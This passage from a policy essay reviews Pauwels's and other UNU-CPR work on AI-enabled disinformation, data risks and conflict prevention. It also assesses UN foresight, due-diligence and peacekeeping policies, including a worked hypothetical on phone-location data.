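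Manipulators can send people deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of video or sound made with AI. Pauwels describes a method that researchers in Israel published in August 2019. The software locates the features of a face in a video and fits another person's face over them, without needing to be trained on either person. Forgers had previously needed many images of each target. Tools have since improved so much that the easy forgery she worried about is already possible.

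Her examples of harm are older and simpler. In South Africa, people spread manipulated videos to encourage attacks on Nigerian businesses. The extremist group ISIL used doctored videos in its propaganda, then exploited the anti-Muslim backlash to recruit. Neither case depended on deepfakes. A false caption on a genuine video of a burning shop may be enough to cause harm if viewers already expect the worst of their neighbours, so more realistic forgeries may add less danger than they seem to.

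Pauwels's Africa study applies the argument to elections. She mainly argues that AI and personal data let campaigns aim disinformation, hate speech and forgeries at the voters most likely to respond, and that the damage outlasts the vote. Andrea Ostheimer, who ran the foundation's New York office, writes in the foreword that such technologies "dramatically change the social fabric". On this view, even an accurately counted election can leave ethnic groups more afraid of each other.

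UNU-CPR returned to the subject, with different authors, in *Disinformation and Peacebuilding in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Fournier-Tombs, Albrecht and Brubaker, 2024). The United Nations University describes the project as the first phase of a feasibility study on AI policies that take account of conflict, run jointly with the peacebuilding organisation Interpeace. The team worked with researchers in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

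Fournier-Tombs and colleagues make more cautious claims than Pauwels. They write that people have "begun to" link generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, to disinformation campaigns and to hate speech against women and minorities. They conclude that social media companies know too little about local information environments to spot disinformation everywhere they operate, and that peacebuilders should study local media before planning a project. They also see AI as part of the remedy because it can help fact-checkers. Their work in three countries can show how a rumour spreads in a particular place, but not how much violence AI has added.

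### Manipulation and the platforms

Pauwels offers little evidence of how well emotional targeting works. The one figure she gives concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a message designed to trick the recipient. An AI system that had analysed how people behaved on a social network did this more than six times as efficiently as humans, and a larger share of its targets fell for it. This is weak evidence about incitement, because clicking on a link is a much smaller step than attacking a neighbour. But a campaign that leaves most people unmoved could still be dangerous, since a minority can carry out mob violence.

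Chesterman (2026) argues in *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions*, a brief for UNU-CPR, that manipulation also distorts what people think others believe. It can therefore work without changing anyone's own opinions. His example is climate policy, where people underestimate how many others support action. A similar mistake could be deadly in a conflict, because villagers who have no wish to fight may arm themselves if they wrongly believe that the next village is preparing to attack.

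Chesterman mainly argues that the problem is "structural, not merely informational". A few companies decide what billions of people see, and they earn more from content that holds attention than from content that is true. Generative AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce. He thinks the greatest risk is saturation, where people see so much doubtful material that they stop trusting any source. Data protection restricts the personal data that manipulators can use for targeting, but it can also keep researchers from seeing who is targeting whom.

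The brief is a policy argument and contains no new measurements. If Chesterman is right, the UN has much less control over the manipulation of civilians than over the exposure of their data. A UN agency can avoid leaking refugees' iris scans by never collecting them, but that would do little to stop a militia leader from frightening people on social media, because the platform already holds the data he needs and will sell him advertising.

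## What Pauwels and UNU-CPR propose that the UN do

### The Global Foresight Observatory

Much of the danger Pauwels describes comes from companies, governments and armed groups that the UN does not control. Her first proposal, in the 2019 report she wrote at UNU-CPR, was a Global Foresight Observatory through which the UN would plan for this danger with some of them. Its public and private members would share one method for writing scenarios, work out who has a stake as technologies combine, and develop strategies for using new tools responsibly in conflict prevention.

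She described such a scenario in the World Economic Forum's *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli*. Attackers corrupt the software of an automated biology laboratory, use it to produce drug-resistant bacteria, spread them by drone, and frighten people on social media with warnings about contaminated antibiotics. The laboratory, a drone regulator, a health ministry and a social media company would each see one part of the attack. By working through the scenario together, they could learn which of them is best placed to stop the attack. The attack may be very unlikely, since all four steps have to succeed. If each had a one in ten chance, the plan would work once in 10,000 attempts.

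The UN does not appear to have set up the Observatory, but several newer bodies do parts of its proposed work. The General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, following a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. Onmanorama (2026) reports that the panel has 40 experts from every region and launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists to help assess where new technology will affect the UN's work. UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, demonstrated a tool that it planned to launch across the UN in December 2025. GESDA, a Geneva foundation outside the UN, promised an "Anticipation Observatory" by 2026.

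These projects mostly collect expert knowledge about where technology is heading. Pauwels wanted companies and governments to work out how somebody might misuse it. They would have to discuss their own weaknesses in front of competitors and rivals, which is probably the hardest part of her proposal to carry out.

### The 2020 recommendations

In her 2020 brief for the Global Center, Pauwels discusses when the UN should use a tool at all. Her first recommendations are that the UN engage with companies, civil society and aid organisations, and that these groups share guidance and agree on what the risks are. She does not think companies' own ethics principles are enough, because organisations in the global North wrote most of them, outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone follows them, and the principles seldom cover what happens when technologies combine.

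The second group would create a theory of harm, her term for an agreed method of weighing a tool's benefits for prevention against its harm to civilian security and human rights. She found no such method in the UN's prevention work. It would include some fairly ordinary rules for handling data. Purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose an agency collected it for. Data minimisation means collecting no more than that purpose requires. Phase-gate review requires a project to pass a check before each new stage, so that a promising prototype does not enter daily use without review.

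The third group of proposals concerns human rights impact assessments. Assessors would examine a tool's design, development and use, and follow the data from collection to sharing. They would consult outside researchers and advocacy groups from the start, and consider how somebody might steal or reverse engineer the technology. Pauwels also wants independent evaluators to check whether the tool has any predictive power.

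The last group of proposals deals with accountability and remedy. Before using a tool, the UN should ask whether it could repair the harm the tool might cause, and be most careful where it could not. People who are harmed should have places to take complaints, including national courts and international human rights bodies.

Pauwels adds that the UN should deploy dual-use technologies only "when their compliance with human rights can be demonstrated", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the tool. She does not explain how this rule fits with weighing benefits against risks. The most sensible reading is that the UN should weigh a tool's benefits against its remaining risks only after the tool has been shown to comply, since otherwise a large enough benefit could excuse any violation.

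### A hypothetical case: phone records and attacks on villages

Suppose a peacekeeping mission protects 300 villages and can send out ten patrols a day. It asks a mobile phone company for records of which mast each phone connects to, hoping to notice when people flee ahead of an attack. Pauwels's criteria are specific enough to apply to this case, though she does not work through one like it.

The benefit depends on what the mission would know anyway. If a local contact usually calls within an hour of people leaving, and the location data takes forty minutes to process, the project gains up to twenty minutes. If only one alarm in seven is right, as in the earlier calculation, patrols answering ten alarms would find one or two real emergencies, which could still be well worth doing.

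The mission then has to consider who else could obtain the data. The phone company already holds the records, and the government that licenses it can probably demand them. The UN would add to that danger by introducing a second copy, a contractor with access to it, and software that turns raw records into a map of people in flight. An armed group that could not analyse the records could read the map. Removing names helps less than it seems to, because a phone that is in one house every night and at the school every weekday probably belongs to the teacher. Even a headcount can be dangerous, because if 400 phones move from a village into one valley, the count reveals where the families are hiding.

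Some of the harm would be permanent, because a villager who gets a new phone number still can't erase a location history that an armed group has copied. The data could also get an innocent person killed, because a trader who passes the UN base every week leaves the same trail as an informant.

Pauwels notes that responsibility for such a death might fall on the system's designer, its supplier, another vendor or the international organisation that sponsored it. Each could blame the others, so the mission should name the official who answers for the project, open a complaints channel and set aside money for compensation before it collects any data. The national courts that Pauwels mentions would be of limited use against the UN itself, because a 1946 convention gives it immunity from lawsuits unless it waives it.

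Phase gates for the project might look like this:

| Gate | What the mission must show | When it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before design | The data would add something to what local contacts provide | A telephone hotline would work as well |
| Before a live trial | Old records reveal past attacks early enough for a patrol to arrive | The alarms come too late, or too many are false |
| Before wider use | A hostile group could do little with whatever the mission receives | The mission cannot keep the results from likely attackers |
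| Every three months | Patrols arrive sooner, and complaints reach someone who can act on them | Response times have not improved, or somebody has misused the data |

The UN should reject a project at the outset if the government's own forces are among the likely attackers and can demand the results, or if the mission has no patrols to spare. In other cases, a smaller project might be acceptable. The phone company could use its own computers to count phones, alert the mission only when a village empties suddenly, and delete the counts after two days. Purpose limitation would bar the mission from later using the same records to hunt for a rebel commander, however useful they might be.

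### Albrecht and the precautionary principle

Three years after the brief, UNU-CPR published a discussion paper by Albrecht (2023), *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention*, which recommends that the UN apply the precautionary principle. This usually means that if a tool might do serious harm, uncertainty about how likely that harm is counts as a reason to hold back. Developers would first test a model in a controlled setting, such as the UN Futures Lab or the UN departments that handle political affairs and peacekeeping. Field missions could use it only after approval, as with a new medicine.

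Albrecht cites Pauwels's brief on surveillance and automation bias, and agrees with her that the UN should avoid harm and give affected people a say. He goes further on procedure by suggesting where the tests could take place. His idea of harm is also broader. Pauwels worries mainly about data or tools reaching people who would misuse them, while Albrecht argues that a prediction can wrong people even when everyone handling it is honest. He draws on Rainer Mühlhoff, a researcher in Berlin, who notes that a model's predictions about each person are based mostly on data about other people. Somebody who never gave the UN any information can therefore be watched more closely, and that harm is immediate while the benefit is only projected.

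Albrecht also wants governments and affected communities to help decide on the categories in the data before anyone builds a model. To simplify data entry, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo merged many of the militias known as Mayi-Mayi into a single category in SAGE, its incident database. A model trained on those entries could attribute one group's attacks to another.

He is nevertheless more hopeful about prediction than Pauwels. He writes that academics have produced tools that "can accurately predict conflict" and warns that too much caution would mean losing their benefits. His assessment is too generous, given how badly models in Colombia and Indonesia forecast new outbreaks of violence. Much of his own evidence is also less encouraging. He reports that SAGE and Qatalog, a UN Global Pulse tool that follows public radio and Twitter in 39 languages, record events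 but don't forecast them. He also quotes a study by Dirk Druet, a former UN official, which found that few if any commercial tools were precise enough for peacekeepers to act on.

The comparison with medicine has limits. The peacekeeping department would be approving tools for its own missions, whereas a drug regulator does not treat patients. A laboratory also cannot reproduce an armed group that changes its behaviour once it learns it is being tracked. Outside reviewers and a small field trial between the laboratory and general use would strengthen Albrecht's scheme.

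### Thresholds, proof and power

Neither Pauwels nor Albrecht says how much risk is too much. Suppose, for example, that the phone project would save 20 lives a year and that a leak would lead to 50 deaths. On average, the project would save more lives than it loses as long as the chance of a leak is below 40% a year. If it would save only five lives a year, the limit falls to 10%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a leak that precisely, and Pauwels prefers foresight partly because it does not require such estimates.

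The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) gives a partial answer in a June draft of the *UN Secretary-General’s Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023). Under the draft, agencies rank harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether delay would make them harder to repair. They use likelihood only to rank harms of equal severity. This is a reasonable way to decide which harms to work on first, but it does not settle the phone case, where the attacks that the project might prevent are as grave as the leak. Pauwels could best reply that a theory of harm would still make officials write down their assumptions. For example, a commander who had to sign a statement that the chance of a leak was below one in ten would at least have to ask the people who run the servers.

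Pauwels's demand for proof raises a different problem. Some effects of a tool appear only once people use it, so nobody can demonstrate full compliance in advance. Missions already question villagers in person, which also exposes informants, without having to meet this standard. If the UN took the rule literally, it might reject a tool that would save more people than its current methods. Pauwels could answer that phase gates let proof build up gradually, first from old data and later from a limited trial. Waiting also does little harm while there is hardly any evidence that the more intrusive tools give better warnings. If a careful trial showed that one of them saved lives, waiting would do more harm and the case for strict proof would be much weaker.

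The UN's dependence on others is harder to deal with. It buys many of its tools from private companies, and the industry is highly concentrated. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the AI panel reported estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China another 15%. The UN is a small customer in this market. It also cannot stop a member state from buying surveillance technology or demanding records from a local phone company.

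Pauwels proposes contracts and technical controls that keep sensitive tools from spreading. OHCHR adds that agencies can increase their influence by setting terms before they sign, joining with other buyers and being ready to leave. These measures don't bind governments, but the UN controls what it collects, stores and gives away. In an OHCHR example, an agency supplies biometric equipment to a police force, which uses it to track human rights defenders. The agency has contributed to the abuse and should stop supplying the equipment and consider helping the victims obtain a remedy. The UN therefore has the most reason to collect less data where it has the least influence over the authorities.

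### What the UN has adopted

The UN had decided to write rules for its own use of technology before Pauwels's brief came out. The Secretary-General asked OHCHR for guidance in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which the UN Human Rights Council (2023) dates to June 2020, three months before the brief. The guidance covers human rights due diligence, in which an organisation identifies the harm its work may do to people's rights, acts to prevent it and accounts for the results. According to UNHCR's *Human rights due diligence*, the guidance applies to all UN entities and also sets out the approach that partners, suppliers and member states can expect.

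This is close to what Pauwels wanted from impact assessments, but weaker in two ways. Digital Watch's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023) notes that the guidance is non-binding. The guidance also lacks her rule about proof, at least in the 2023 draft, where OHCHR says it is not meant to limit the use of technology. An agency should "consider not proceeding" only where nothing can be done about a harm. OHCHR does suggest that agencies start discussing "red lines", meaning technologies too dangerous to use at all. An older due diligence policy covers only UN support to outside security forces, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2022).

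The UN adopted a separate digital strategy for peacekeeping in 2021. Albrecht quotes its warning of "collective data harms", including "behavioural surveillance" and "information disorder". Pauwels uses much the same vocabulary and probably wrote one of the background papers, but this does not show that the warning came from her.

Missions have since used AI, mostly on data they already had. The Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025), which Druet co-wrote, describes a system called Unite Wave that transcribes, translates and analyses radio broadcasts for missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Lebanon. The Kampala laboratory tried the same thing on a smaller scale in Uganda. In South Sudan, AI has helped to map displacement caused by floods and the violence that followed.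 The UN also has ethical principles for AI and a data protection policy for the Secretariat. But five years after the brief, it had made much less progress on the checks that Pauwels thought should come before deployment. Druet and his co-author write that impact assessments, due diligence and accountability mechanisms "remain nascent".

The UN has moved faster on false information, partly because it endangers peacekeepers. Between 2019 and 2022 the Security Council added language on disinformation to the mandates of its four largest peacekeeping missions, according to the International Peace Institute's *Disinformation against UN Peacekeeping Ops* (2022). The peacekeeping department created an Information Integrity Unit in 2023. In a UN Peacekeeping survey of staff in those four missions, 44% reported that misinformation or disinformation was becoming more common.

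The UN Department of Peace Operations followed with a policy on 16 December 2024, *Information Integrity in Peacekeeping Settings* (2024), which is due for review in December 2026. Missions monitor online discussion every day, analyse it, respond and evaluate the response. They may send more patrols to an area at risk, report fake accounts to the platforms or press for an investigation into hate speech. This lets missions act directly on a warning, but it also makes monitoring what people say routine, which is the kind of practice Pauwels wanted the UN to assess before adopting. Reading public posts is much less intrusive than tracking phones, but a mission could expose people in the same way if it stores the names of its critics or of those who warn it about others.

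Budget cuts make these proposals harder to carry out. The Challenges Forum paper describes missions shrinking as the UN saves money, and says the UN80 reform programme may push the organisation's innovation teams to introduce digital tools faster. Few people are available to check those tools. UN Peacekeeping describes its headquarters team for digital transformation as small, and the ITU's *Human Rights*, which reproduces part of the Global Digital Compact, shows that OHCHR's advice service on digital rights depends on voluntary funding. Cuts could also weaken human review in the field if a mission replaces local staff with software that summarises radio and social media, because those staff are the people most likely to notice the software's mistakes.
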